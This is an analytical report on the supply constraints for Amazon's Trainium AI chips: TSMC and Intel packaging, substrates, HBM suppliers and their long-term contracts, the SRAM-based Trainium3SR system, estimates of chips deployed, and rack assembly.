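A 2025 claim that Marvell cut its CoWoS-R orders for 2026 has no clear origin, so it deserves no more weight than a market rumour. If true, it would fit the account in which Marvell lost Trainium3, because Marvell would need less CoWoS-R as Amazon moved on from Trainium2. It would also fit Amazon, instead of Marvell, ordering the packaging for Trainium2.

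A cut in Marvell's CoWoS orders would be weak evidence of how many chips Amazon gets. Orders for Trainium3 packaging would appear under Alchip or Annapurna, and the report about Alchip's reservation describes a significant increase. A cut by Marvell would also have little effect on TSMC. Morgan Stanley forecast in July 2025 that customers worldwide would want a million CoWoS wafers in 2026, according to SemiMedia's *Nvidia expected to take 60% of CoWoS wafer supply by 2026* (2025). Cancelling all the wafers Marvell needed for Trainium2 would have removed less than 4% of that demand, and other customers were waiting.

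### Packaging outside TSMC

Some customers already get around TSMC's limits by using other companies. In the same Morgan Stanley forecast, Nvidia needed about 595,000 wafers in 2026 but TSMC was to handle only 510,000, leaving about 85,000 for outside firms. AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor, an American packaging company, and UMC, a Taiwanese foundry, as beneficiaries of the overflow. TSMC can also do the delicate bonding itself and send the finished assemblies to a packaging company for mounting on the substrate.

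Trainium's packaging looks like a good candidate for outsourcing because its interposers are fairly small, and packaging companies such as Amkor and Taiwan's ASE have their own organic interposers. An outside firm would still have to match TSMC's wiring and pass tests with each type of memory, and Alchip would probably have to adapt the layout. Patel and colleagues mention that Marvell has package designs at other vendors, but they don't link these to Trainium.

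Intel offers a different method, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge). It connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, placed only where fine wiring is needed, instead of through an interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, which Intel (2026) promotes for large AI chips, also runs vertical connections through the bridges to improve power delivery. Much of the work takes place in New Mexico, where Intel reopened a dormant factory in January 2024 with the help of $500 million from the US government, according to Ars Technica's *Intel is going all-in on advanced chip packaging* (2026). EMIB could therefore reduce a customer's dependence on Taiwan.

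In April 2026 WIRED, citing several sources, reported that Intel was in continuing talks with Google and Amazon about packaging their AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel reportedly in talks with Google and Amazon over advanced packaging*. DIGITIMES later noted that foreign media had repeatedly named both companies as early adopters, but that Intel hadn't disclosed its customers. Those reports may all come from the same few sources.

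The evidence for Google is stronger. It has reportedly chosen EMIB-T over CoWoS-L for a future TPU codenamed Humufish (Shilov, 2026, *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*) and booked Intel to package more than three million TPUs in 2028 (James, 2026, *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*). Nothing as specific has emerged about Amazon. Its 2024 agreement with Intel covers other products, a networking chip for AI systems and a custom Xeon processor (Intel, 2024).

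Intel still has to show that it can make these packages in volume. According to GeekRadar's *Intel’s 120 mm AI package makes room for memory from three suppliers* (2026), Intel told reporters on 4 December 2026 that it had started the first batches of an EMIB-T package about 120 millimetres per side and had validated memory from all three HBM makers. A month earlier, MediaTek's managers had to address rumours about EMIB yields on an earnings call, according to Jay Liu's *MediaTek pins second ASIC project and customer to 2028* (2026).

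Amazon is unlikely to get much help from Intel before 2028. Moving to EMIB would require a new package design and perhaps rearranged connections on the compute die, and Trainium4's servers are due in the second half of 2027. If Amazon signs with Intel, a later chip or a second version of Trainium4 is more likely to benefit than Trainium3.

### Substrates and glass cloth

Chips packaged by another company still need substrates. Morgan Stanley named substrates and HBM as the main constraints on AI chips in April 2026, according to Wallstreetcn. These substrates use ABF, an insulating film that comes almost entirely from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Trainium's substrate has twenty layers, which makes it slow to produce and easy to spoil. If each layer came out right 99% of the time, only 82% of the finished substrates would work, compared with 90% for a ten-layer design.

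Substrates also have a core reinforced with glass cloth. Large packages need a special grade that expands very little with heat, which limits warping. Most of this grade comes from another Japanese company, Nittobo. EMIB could make this shortage worse because it moves the bridges into the substrate, making the substrate larger and more complicated.

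## High-bandwidth memory and its three makers

Only three companies make leading-edge high-bandwidth memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Morgan Stanley also named this memory as a main constraint. If SemiAnalysis is right, Amazon has used all three suppliers for Trainium. When it changed suppliers between Trainium2 and Trainium3, the chip's memory became about 70% faster.

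### How a stack is built

HBM stores data the way ordinary computer memory, or DRAM, does, holding each bit as an electric charge. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, while a standard server memory module has 64 and sits several centimetres from the processor.

To build a stack, the manufacturer etches thousands of vertical holes through each DRAM die and fills them with copper. It grinds the dies thinner than a human hair, stacks 8 or 12 of them and joins them with micro-bumps. A base die at the bottom passes data between the DRAM dies and the processor.

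Stacks with more layers are harder to make. Twelve layers have to fit into the same height as eight, so each die must be thinner, and thin dies bend and crack easily. Heat from the lower layers also has to escape through more silicon. One bad joint can ruin the whole stack. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, about 92% of 8-layer stacks work, compared with about 89% of 12-layer stacks.

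### Why there are only three makers

An HBM maker has to be good at both making advanced DRAM and stacking it, and few companies still make advanced DRAM. Price crashes drove out several, including Germany's Qimonda, which went bankrupt in 2009, and Japan's Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012 and was then bought by Micron. China's CXMT is the nearest challenger, but US export rules limit the machines it can buy.

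Even an experienced DRAM maker can struggle to produce HBM that customers will accept. Samsung is the largest memory maker, yet it took much longer than its two rivals to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests. Each customer tests HBM with its own chip, which can take months, so a buyer can't quickly switch suppliers.

The three companies can't expand quickly either. A new memory factory takes more than three years to start production, according to remarks by Samsung's memory chief reported in Wallstreetcn. Micron has said that HBM3E also needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary DRAM for the same number of bits. The next generations will need still more, because their dies are larger and have more layers of wiring.

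### From Samsung to SK Hynix and Micron

A chip's memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read each second, follows from a simple formula:

bandwidth = stacks × connections per stack × rate per connection ÷ 8

Dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. For Trainium2 and Trainium3, the table applies the formula to the rates that Patel and colleagues report and lists the suppliers they name. The Trainium4 row is calculated backwards from Amazon's latest targets, and its suppliers come from press reports.

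| Chip | Suppliers | Memory | Rate per connection | Bandwidth | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Samsung | 4 stacks of HBM3E, 8 layers | 5.7 Gb/s | 4 × 1,024 × 5.7 ÷ 8 = 2.9 TB/s | 4 × 24 = 96 GB |
| Trainium3 | SK Hynix and Micron | 4 stacks of HBM3E, 12 layers | 9.6 Gb/s | 4 × 1,024 × 9.6 ÷ 8 = 4.9 TB/s | 4 × 36 = 144 GB |
| Trainium4 | Samsung and SK Hynix (in talks) | 8 stacks of HBM4, probably 12 layers | About 12 Gb/s (implied) | 24.6 TB/s | 8 × 36 = 288 GB |

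AWS also gives a memory bandwidth of 4.9 terabytes per second for Trainium3, which supports the reported rate but doesn't confirm the suppliers' names. Trainium3's larger memory capacity comes entirely from taller stacks, with twelve dies per stack compared with eight in Trainium2. Both chips use dies that hold 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes.

Patel and colleagues blame Trainium2's low data rate on Samsung, whose HBM3E they consider clearly worse than its rivals'. The rate was low even for the older HBM3, which the industry standard allows to run at 6.4 gigabits per second. But if Amazon mixed HBM3 with HBM3E, as SemiAnalysis suggested in 2024, it gave up some speed to use whichever memory was available.

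Trainium2's own circuits may also have limited its memory speed. Marvell had trouble with the interposer that carries the memory signals, and Trainium3 has a new compute die as well as new suppliers. Trainium3 probably needed better memory to reach 9.6 gigabits per second, but Trainium2 might not have reached that rate even with SK Hynix's stacks.

The difference matters most when a model is generating an answer. For each token (a word or part of a word), the chips must read all the model weights used to produce it. Xie and colleagues report that Ergo, the model Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. At one byte per parameter, storing the model takes at least eight Trainium3 chips.

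Those eight chips can read 55 gigabytes in about 1.4 milliseconds, which limits a single user to roughly 715 tokens per second if the chips generate one token at a time. At Trainium2's memory bandwidth, the limit would be about 425 tokens per second. Real speeds are lower because the chips must also exchange results and read the stored context of the conversation.

### Eight stacks for Trainium4

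The reported eight stacks fit Amazon's figures well. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 connections, and each connection would need to run at 12 gigabits per second to reach the new target of five times Trainium3's bandwidth. The previous year's target of four times Trainium3's bandwidth would have needed only 9.6 gigabits per second, the rate Trainium3 already uses.

Amazon therefore seems to expect faster memory than it did a year ago. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits per second. Memory makers sell faster versions, but 12 gigabits per second is close to the top of their range. The extra speed probably comes from HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4. Annapurna's Nafea Bshara confirmed at re:Invent that Trainium4 will use both HBM4 and HBM4E, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Amazon in Talks With Samsung and SK Hynix for Next-Gen Memory*. Amazon might use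 one kind in each of the chip's two versions, or start with HBM4 and switch later.

Trainium4's target of twice Trainium3's memory capacity implies 36 gigabytes per stack, which 12 layers of 24-gigabit dies would provide. Eight layers of the 32-gigabit dies planned for HBM4E would provide 32 gigabytes per stack and 256 in total, about 1.8 times Trainium3's capacity. With 12-layer stacks, each Trainium4 would use 96 DRAM dies, compared with 48 for Trainium3 and 32 for Trainium2.

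The same Korean report says Amazon is negotiating with Samsung and SK Hynix but hasn't signed a supply agreement. *Even Amazon is in line to buy Samsung's HBM4 chips* (Shaik, 2026) also describes the talks but appears to rely on the same report, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

Samsung's return as a supplier is plausible because its memory has improved. On its October 2026 earnings call, Samsung said HBM4 sales had more than tripled in a quarter and made up about 60% of its HBM revenue. In *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*, an iNews24 report on the call, 권 (2026) adds that Samsung plans to start mass production of HBM4E in the first half of 2027 and increase it in the second. That timing would suit Trainium4's schedule.

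### TSMC's part in HBM4

HBM4 also makes some of the memory supply depend on TSMC. Memory makers traditionally produced the base die in their own DRAM factories, but DRAM processes make fairly slow transistors. HBM4's base die handles twice as many connections, so a foundry's logic process suits it better. In 2024 SK Hynix agreed to have TSMC make its HBM4 base dies. Micron kept making its own for HBM4 but chose TSMC for HBM4E.

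Samsung makes the die in its own foundry, on a 4-nanometre process, so it can supply Amazon with HBM4 that contains no TSMC silicon. TSMC still has to join the stacks to the compute dies. Samsung says the die's yield is the highest its foundry has achieved so early in mass production.

If each base die covers about 110 square millimetres, the eight in a Trainium4 would cover about 880, more than a single compute die. SK Hynix's base die reportedly uses a 12-nanometre process, so it doesn't compete for the wafers that Amazon and Nvidia are short of. But TSMC also offers custom base dies on its 3-nanometre process, and those would compete for the same wafers.

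### A sold-out market

All three makers reported record results in the autumn of 2026. The table draws on 권 for Samsung, Wallstreetcn for Micron, and *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026) for SK Hynix.

| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarter | Revenue of 104.6 trillion won, 80% operating margin | Memory revenue of 140.7 trillion won | Revenue of $54.2 billion, 87% gross margin |
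| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices settled | Sold out | Mostly under contract |
| Long-term contracts | 14 customers | 10 customers, 10 more in talks | 26 agreements |
| Output committed | Over 50% of capacity for 2027 and 2028 | Target of 60–70% of capacity in 2030 | Over 75% of 2027 output |

SK Hynix went further and said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. That includes orders still under negotiation, since signed contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for the next two years. It also said customers were requesting more than twice what it could supply, but these requests may be inflated, like the forecasts TSMC receives.

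Customers' advance payments are better evidence, because few customers would pay large deposits for memory they didn't expect to use. Micron's customers have committed $32 billion, most of it in cash deposits. Samsung's total advances rose 70.4% in the first half of 2026, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung advances jump 70% amid shift to long-term memory deals*.

The contracts are also much stricter than they used to be. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, described the old ones as little more than one-year handshakes. Most of the new ones run for about five years and are "take-or-pay", so a customer must pay for the agreed quantity even if it doesn't collect it. *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (박, 2026) reports that Samsung extends its five-year contracts by a year every year, while SK Hynix adjusts prices and deposits for each customer.

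The price in these contracts can usually change during the term. Most of Micron's contracts set a minimum and a maximum price, and Mehrotra said that even at the minimum, Micron would earn a gross margin well above any past peak in the industry (박 reported his remarks in August). A customer that signs gets more certainty about supply but can lose a lot of money if demand for AI falls.

None of the three companies publishes its HBM prices. Micron says HBM prices rose sharply for 2027, narrowing the gap between its margins on HBM and on ordinary DRAM, so ordinary DRAM must have been more profitable. SK Hynix also expects the gap to narrow, according to 박 (2026) in *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*. Since the same factories can make either kind of memory, HBM customers have to pay enough to keep the makers from switching to server memory, which Amazon also buys for its ordinary servers.

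Some customers are ordering shorter stacks to cope with the shortage. SK Hynix described this on its call as a way to build more accelerators from a limited supply of memory. 董's *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* cites press rumours that Nvidia is one of these customers. If Amazon used 8-layer stacks in Trainium3, the same memory dies would supply 50% more chips, but each chip would have 96 gigabytes instead of 144. Models would then have to be spread over more chips, which would cancel some of the benefit.

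Trainium3 faces a further risk because it uses HBM3E while the makers are moving to HBM4. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the last quarter of 2026. Nvidia is also moving to HBM4, which should leave more HBM3E for Amazon unless the makers convert their production lines faster than demand for the older memory falls.

### What is known of Amazon's contracts

Amazon probably has a long-term memory contract with Samsung. In July 2026 Samsung said it had signed five-year deals with five big data-centre customers, but didn't name the customers. According to 박's comparison of the three makers, people in the industry believe the five are AWS, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. That list is a guess, but a sensible one, because few other companies buy memory on that scale.

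Such a contract might not provide any memory for Trainium. Samsung's deals cover ordinary DRAM and flash storage, which Amazon needs in huge quantities for its other servers, and SemiAnalysis doesn't list Samsung as a supplier for Trainium3. SK Hynix says its 14 long-term customers include large cloud companies, and Amazon could be one of them.

The reported talks over Trainium4 are hard to reconcile with a sold-out market. Samsung says it has sold all of its 2027 HBM, and SK Hynix has settled next year's volumes with its main customers. Memory for servers due in the second half of 2027 has to reach the packaging line by about the middle of that year. Amazon may have reserved a total quantity earlier and still be negotiating prices or the mix of HBM4 and HBM4E. It may also need most of the memory in 2028, if Trainium4 starts slowly. If neither explanation holds, Amazon is late in securing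 its supply.

Nvidia signed a multi-year agreement with SK Hynix to develop and supply memory, as Shilov (2026) reported in June in *Nvidia and SK hynix ink multi-year memory co-development and supply agreement*. The agreement gives Nvidia an earlier claim than Amazon on the output of a supplier that both companies rely on.

The reports about Trainium4 don't mention Micron, although SemiAnalysis names it as a supplier for Trainium3. Micron had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM by September, so it may have little left to offer. Alternatively, Amazon may already have an agreement with Micron that the Korean newspaper didn't know about.

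The talks also suggest that Amazon buys the memory for Trainium4 itself, even if Alchip orders some other components. That would make sense in a shortage, because Amazon can afford much larger deposits than Alchip.

### Trainium3SR

Amazon has also found a way to run some inference without HBM. Trainium3SR, announced on 1 December 2026, divides each request between two kinds of chip. Trainium3 processes the user's input, and a separate in-house chip generates the response, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System With Ergo Output Up to 2,200 Tokens* (2026). The second chip's on-die memory is SRAM.

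SRAM suits this second stage, called decoding, because it avoids the trip to a separate memory stack. Amazon says Ergo can produce up to 2,200 tokens per second on the system. Reading 55 gigabytes for each token at that speed would require about 121 terabytes per second, roughly the combined HBM bandwidth of 25 Trainium3 chips. Spreading the model over 25 chips wouldn't be enough, because they would have less than half a millisecond per token to read the weights and exchange results for every layer. Software that predicts several tokens at once can reduce the bandwidth needed, and Amazon may be using it here.

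SRAM takes up a lot of silicon because it normally needs six transistors for each bit, whereas DRAM needs one transistor and a capacitor. An SRAM cell covers about 0.021 square micrometres on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and its current 3-nanometre ones, so the cells for one byte take about 0.17 square micrometres. The circuits that select and read the cells bring the total to roughly 0.25.

| | Silicon per gigabyte | Space in the package per gigabyte |
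|---|---|---|
| SRAM | About 250 mm² | About 250 mm² |
| HBM3E, 12 layers | About 37 mm² | About 3 mm² |

The HBM figures assume dies of 110 square millimetres and leave out the base die. On these estimates, SRAM needs about seven times as much silicon per byte as HBM and, because HBM is stacked, about 80 times as much space in the package. An 800-square-millimetre die made entirely of SRAM would hold only 3.2 gigabytes. Real chips hold much less. The first inference chip from the start-up Groq, made on an older process, had 230 megabytes.

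Holding all of Ergo in SRAM at one byte per parameter would take about 340 of those memory-only dies. Storing each parameter in four bits would halve that number. Amazon may instead keep part of the model in the Trainium3 chips' HBM and use the SRAM only for the data that must be read fastest.

Trainium3SR therefore reduces Amazon's need for HBM but does not remove it, because every Trainium3 in the system still has four stacks. The saving depends on how many Trainium3 chips Amazon would otherwise have used for decoding. For users who can accept slower answers, HBM is probably still cheaper, because a chip can read the weights once and use them for many users at once.

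"In-house" most likely means Annapurna did the front-end design, as it did for Trainium3. Amazon hasn't named a company for the layout. Alchip is the obvious candidate because it laid out Trainium3, but Marvell has promoted its own compact SRAM designs for custom chips.

The new chip moves some of Amazon's demand from memory makers to foundries. If TSMC makes it on a 3-nanometre process, it will use the same scarce wafers as Trainium3. But the chip might save packaging capacity, because a chip without HBM usually does not need an interposer.

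## How many Trainium chips Amazon can get

Amazon is probably installing between 1 million and 1.5 million Trainium chips a year. It doesn't publish the number, so this estimate is based on Jassy's statement in October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*) and on the number of Nvidia chips AWS has said it plans to add. Customers want more Trainium chips than Amazon can install. The main constraint is most likely the supply of 3-nanometre wafers, although memory, electricity and buildings are also short.

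### The scarcest part sets the total

A Trainium3 chip needs two good compute dies, two CoWoS-R assemblies and four HBM stacks, and it earns nothing until it is running in a rack. The number of working chips is therefore the smallest of four numbers:

chips = min(good dies ÷ 2, assemblies ÷ 2, HBM stacks ÷ 4, racks × 32)

The table shows what a million chips would require. The Trainium4 column is based on the eight memory stacks per chip that Patel and colleagues expect, with an assumed 12 layers of memory in each stack.

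| Needed for one million chips | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|
| Good compute dies | 2 million | Not established |
| CoWoS assemblies | 2 million | Not established |
| HBM stacks | 4 million | 8 million |
| DRAM dies in the stacks | 48 million | 96 million |
| 32-chip racks | 31,250 | Not established |

The Trainium3 compute dies would need roughly 50,000 to 69,000 wafers if each die covers 800 square millimetres. The memory would need more, about 83,000 wafers before any losses. This assumes 48 million DRAM dies of 110 square millimetres, with about 579 fitting on each wafer.

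Suppose Amazon had enough dies for 1.2 million chips, memory for 1.3 million, racks for 1.5 million and packaging for 1.6 million. It would get 1.2 million chips, and more packaging wouldn't increase that number. If TSMC then supplied 25% more wafers, output would rise by only 8%, because Amazon would run out of memory at 1.3 million. A big expansion by one supplier can therefore have little effect on Trainium output.

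The parts also have to arrive on time. Compute dies spend months in TSMC's factory, and the HBM has to be ready when packaging starts. A late HBM delivery can delay a quarter's output even if the year's total supply is large enough.

Each Trainium4 chip will use twice as many memory stacks as a Trainium3 chip, so four million stacks are enough for a million Trainium3 chips but only 500,000 Trainium4 chips. According to Haranas, Garman said Trainium4 would have ten times Trainium3's 4-bit computing performance. The 500,000 Trainium4 chips could therefore do five times as much 4-bit work as the million Trainium3 chips, so chip counts alone will be a poor measure of Amazon's computing power once Trainium4 arrives. The Trainium4 chips would also have 2.5 times the total memory bandwidth, but the same total memory capacity.

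### Chips installed so far

Amazon has released only a few figures, and they count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Nearly 500,000 | Trainium2 chips in Project Rainier |
| End of 2025 (forecast) | Over 1 million | Trainium2 chips running Claude |
| March 2026 | 1.4 million | All three Trainium generations |
| October 2026 | One every 14 seconds | New AI accelerators of all kinds, including Nvidia's |

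The first two figures come from Amazon, as reported by TrendForce. Project Rainier is a cluster that Amazon built across several US data centres, mainly for Anthropic. According to TrendForce, Rainier alone would reach a million chips by the end of the year. Amazon would have had to add a chip about every 11 seconds for two months, which is faster than AWS's rate a year later for all accelerators combined. The million probably included chips in other data centres, or chips that were already in racks but not yet switched on.

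The March figure comes from PoweredbyAI's summary of a reporter's visit to the Austin laboratory. According to the same summary, Claude was running on more than a million Trainium2 chips, so Anthropic's models were using at least 70% of all the Trainium chips Amazon had deployed. Anthropic didn't necessarily rent all of them, because AWS also sells access to Claude through Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and Bedrock runs mostly on Trainium.

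One accelerator every 14 seconds is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. Garman said in December that AWS planned to deploy 2 million more Nvidia processors over the next two years. If Amazon spreads them evenly over the two years and was already installing Nvidia processors at that rate in October, about 1 million of the 2.25 million accelerators a year are Nvidia's and the other 1.25 million are Trainium.

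The split could easily be different. If AWS was installing Nvidia chips at a rate of 700,000 a year in October, the Trainium rate would be about 1.55 million a year, and if the Nvidia rate was 1.3 million, the Trainium rate would be about 950,000. Jassy may also have chosen an unusually busy period for his example. At 1.25 million a year since March, Amazon would have deployed about 2.2 million Trainium chips in total by the end of November 2026. The true number is probably a little lower, because Trainium3 servers reached volume production only in the middle of the year.

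### How outside estimates compare

Epoch AI's figures for 2025 add up to 1.085 million Trainium2 chips. Its component model starts from chip counts like these and calculates how many wafers, packages and memory stacks they would use. The model's figure for Amazon's share of packaging depends on the chip count, so it can't be used to check that count.

In late 2025, TrendForce expected shipments of Amazon's custom AI chips to more than double that year and to rise by about 20% in 2026. Applying that growth to Epoch AI's figure would give about 1.3 million chips in 2026, close to the estimate from Jassy's remark. The agreement is encouraging because the two methods share little information. But TrendForce made its forecast before Trainium3 was available, and the forecast covers every AI chip that AWS designs.

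SemiAnalysis sells the most detailed estimates. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, it separately tracks shipments of packaged chips and racks for more than ten versions of Trainium2 and Trainium3, and uses satellite images to follow data centre construction. Comparing all three could show where chips are piling up. The firm shares its volume estimates only with paying clients, so outsiders can't check them.

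In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that Amazon's chip business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold the chips it made that year to AWS and others (Amazon, 2026). SemiAnalysis prices a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, according to TechSpot. If the whole $50 billion came from Trainium3, that would mean 2 million to 2.5 million chips, which is a rough ceiling. The real number must be well below that, because the total also includes Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Nitro, its networking chip. At the same prices, 1.25 million Trainium chips would account for $25 billion to $31 billion of the total.

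Morgan Stanley's forecast of 2 million Trainium3 chips in 2027 would be a 60% increase on the rate estimated for late 2026.

### What customers have reserved

In the April letter, Jassy wrote that Trainium2 had largely sold out and that customers had reserved nearly all of Trainium3 and a significant part of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from wide release. These statements cover chips that Amazon had yet to make, so they show that demand had caught up with its production plans, but not how many more chips it could have rented out.

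Anthropic and OpenAI account for much of the demand. Jassy said in July that both have made multiyear, multi-gigawatt commitments for Trainium capacity, according to StatementDog's transcript of the earnings call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). PoweredbyAI puts OpenAI's share at 2 gigawatts and the value of the deal at $50 billion, while Jassy's letter gives OpenAI's commitment as over $100 billion. The two sums may cover different parts of the arrangement.

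Amazon doesn't say how many chips a gigawatt can power. Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel described three campuses for Anthropic with a combined computing capacity of a little over 1.3 gigawatts, and expected the largest to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips, so each chip must need less than about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server. If a Trainium3 needs between 1 and 2 kilowatts, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would power 1 million to 2 million chips. At 1.25 million chips a year, that is Amazon's entire output for 10 to 19 months.

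Commitments for Trainium had passed $225 billion by the first-quarter earnings call, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Most of AWS's AI contracts run for at least five years, and over five years the commitments would average $45 billion a year. If a customer pays $50,000 over that time to rent one chip, about twice the chip's estimated price, the commitments would cover 4.5 million chips, or more than three years of output at the current rate.

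Amazon's chip revenue is still much smaller than Jassy's $50 billion. The annual rate for Trainium, Graviton and Nitro together was over $20 billion in April and over $25 billion in July. The gap comes mostly from timing, because AWS collects rent over a chip's life, whereas a company that sells chips receives the full price at once. Rental revenue therefore lags behind production while production is growing.

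In July Jassy said AWS wouldn't have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and probably not in 2027. Customers had already reserved most of the capacity AWS was adding in 2027 and some of what it planned for 2028. By the third-quarter call, AWS's backlog of signed contracts had grown from $496 billion to $578 billion, and revenue commitments for Trainium were more than 20 times as high as a year earlier, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Jassy also described deals for hundreds of megawatts or more that extended into 2029.

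He said on that call that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast as AWS installed capacity (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). This suggests that few installed accelerators sit idle. Some of the shortage is also Amazon's choice. Jassy wrote in April that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 Graviton capacity, and that Amazon had refused so that it could serve others.

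### Building the racks

After a chip is packaged, a factory still has to build it into a server. In September 2025 Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel reported that Trainium had had yield problems during assembly, which they considered fairly normal for a new system, and that rack production lagged behind chip production. They thought the three campuses for Anthropic weren't yet earning much, although the buildings looked finished from above.

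Assembly faults mainly delay chips rather than destroy them. A technician can replace a bad cable or send a faulty tray back for repair, whereas a failed CoWoS assembly usually has to be thrown away. The delay is still expensive. At 1.25 million chips a year, each extra week in the factory leaves about 24,000 chips waiting. One missing part can hold up a rack with 32 Trainium3 chips, worth $640,000 to $800,000 at SemiAnalysis's prices.

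The newer racks contain more parts that can run short. Earlier Trainium2 racks connected chips directly to their neighbours. Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel described a later design with four switch trays in the middle of the rack, eight compute trays above them and eight below. The switches let any chip send data to any other without passing it through the chips in between. If Amazon built all its Trainium3 racks this way, a million chips would need 125,000 switch trays.

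Cables and connectors are another risk, because Amazon has relied on very few suppliers for some of them, such as TE for the copper backplane in Trainium2 racks. A backplane is much easier to make than a 3-nanometre die, so a second supplier could probably start production within months. Until then, a fault at one factory could stop finished chips from going into service.

Cooling should cause less trouble, because most first-wave Trainium3 racks are air-cooled. AWS's standard data centres are built for air cooling, and Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel say the buildings for Anthropic are identical to a design that was already five years old. Amazon can put air-cooled racks in such buildings without installing pipes and pumps for liquid cooling. But these racks hold fewer chips than liquid-cooled ones, so Amazon needs more racks, cables and floor space for the same number of chips.

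Trainium3 servers entered volume production around June 2026, and Lee expected this to bring more business to Taiwanese suppliers of cooling parts, assembly and slide rails in the second half of the year. Jassy had written that Trainium3 began shipping at the start of 2026. The gap of about half a year probably reflects small early batches and the time needed to get the racks working. It also fits the production schedule, since many wafers that entered TSMC's factory early in the year would have become finished chips only by summer.

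There are signs that the increase happened. Amazon's capital spending rose from $53.1 billion in the second quarter to $75.9 billion in the third. Wiwynn, a Taiwanese company widely reported to assemble Trainium servers, had record third-quarter revenue, up 62.9% from a year earlier (Lee, 2026, *Wiwynn posts record 3Q26 revenue and profit, boosts US, Malaysia investment*). Neither figure measures Trainium alone, because Amazon also buys Nvidia servers and new buildings, and Wiwynn has other large customers.

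Amazon's spending may slow in the fourth quarter. It spent about $172 billion in the first three quarters and kept its forecast for the year at about $220 billion. That leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, over a third less than it spent in the previous quarter. Amazon may exceed its rounded forecast, or it may have received an unusually large number of servers over the summer.

Trainium4 will make assembly harder again. Its largest configuration links up to 1,152 chips, according to 智东西, compared with 144 for Trainium3, and each chip has twice the bandwidth to its neighbours. Amazon is also adding spare components so that long training runs can continue when something fails, which means more parts to buy and test for every working system.

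### Selling systems to other data centres

By the October call, Amazon planned to start selling complete Trainium systems in late 2027 for use in other companies' data centres. Jassy had written in April that Amazon might well sell racks of its chips to third parties, although *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) described his comments in July as the first indication of such sales.

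Systems are easier to sell than chips alone because Amazon controls the boards, switches and cooling that the chips depend on. But AWS racks were made for AWS buildings and networks. TechSpot reports that Annapurna's engineers are testing Trainium in data centres that AWS didn't build and with different kinds of network equipment. Amazon has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to work out how to sell the systems.

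Selling Trainium chips to outside customers reduces the number AWS can use if chip supply is the limit. For example, selling 100,000 of the 2 million Trainium3 chips forecast for 2027 would leave AWS with 5% fewer. If AWS has spare chips but no power or floor space for them, outside sales put more Trainium chips into use.

AWS has good financial reasons to rent out scarce chips rather than sell them. Jassy says its servers pay back their cost in a little under three years and last at least five or six, so a rented chip earns money for two or three years after that. Customers who rent Trainium also tend to buy storage and ordinary computing from AWS. But a sale brings in cash immediately and leaves the customer to pay for the building. That matters because Amazon's free cash flow was negative $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September 2026 (Amazon, 2026).

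Annapurna may be more willing than AWS to sell Trainium chips to outside buyers. Xie and colleagues write that Annapurna now has its own profit and loss account outside AWS. An outside sale would count towards Annapurna's results even if AWS would have preferred to rent out the chips. Jassy oversees both organisations and would probably have to settle any serious dispute. Amazon hasn't published rules for dividing the chips between outside buyers and AWS, and it has already promised much of its future capacity to Anthropic, OpenAI and others.

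Amazon might avoid some of the conflict by selling an older generation. Xie and colleagues expect the outside sales to involve Trainium3, and Trainium4 should enter production at about the same time. If Trainium4 uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, Amazon could keep making Trainium3 for outside buyers without taking wafers from the newer chip. The two would still compete for packaging, ordinary components and perhaps memory from some of the same makers. AWS might also want to keep the older chips, since short-term rentals of earlier Trainium generations cost more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half.

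### Chips, power or buildings

No published figure shows how much of the unmet demand is due to a shortage of chips and how much to a shortage of power or buildings. Such a split would be hard to interpret because AWS needs all three to add capacity, so it is more useful to know which runs out first. If AWS has 1.25 million chips and exactly enough power and building space to run them, adding only chips, or only power and space, would not increase the number it can run.

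In October 2025 Jassy said that power was the bottleneck and that chips might become one later, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. A year later DeSantis named supply from TSMC as the main challenge. This may not be the shift Jassy had said was possible, because the two men were talking about different things. Jassy was asked about AWS, which needs power and buildings for every chip it installs. DeSantis was discussing a business that would include sales to customers with their own data centres.

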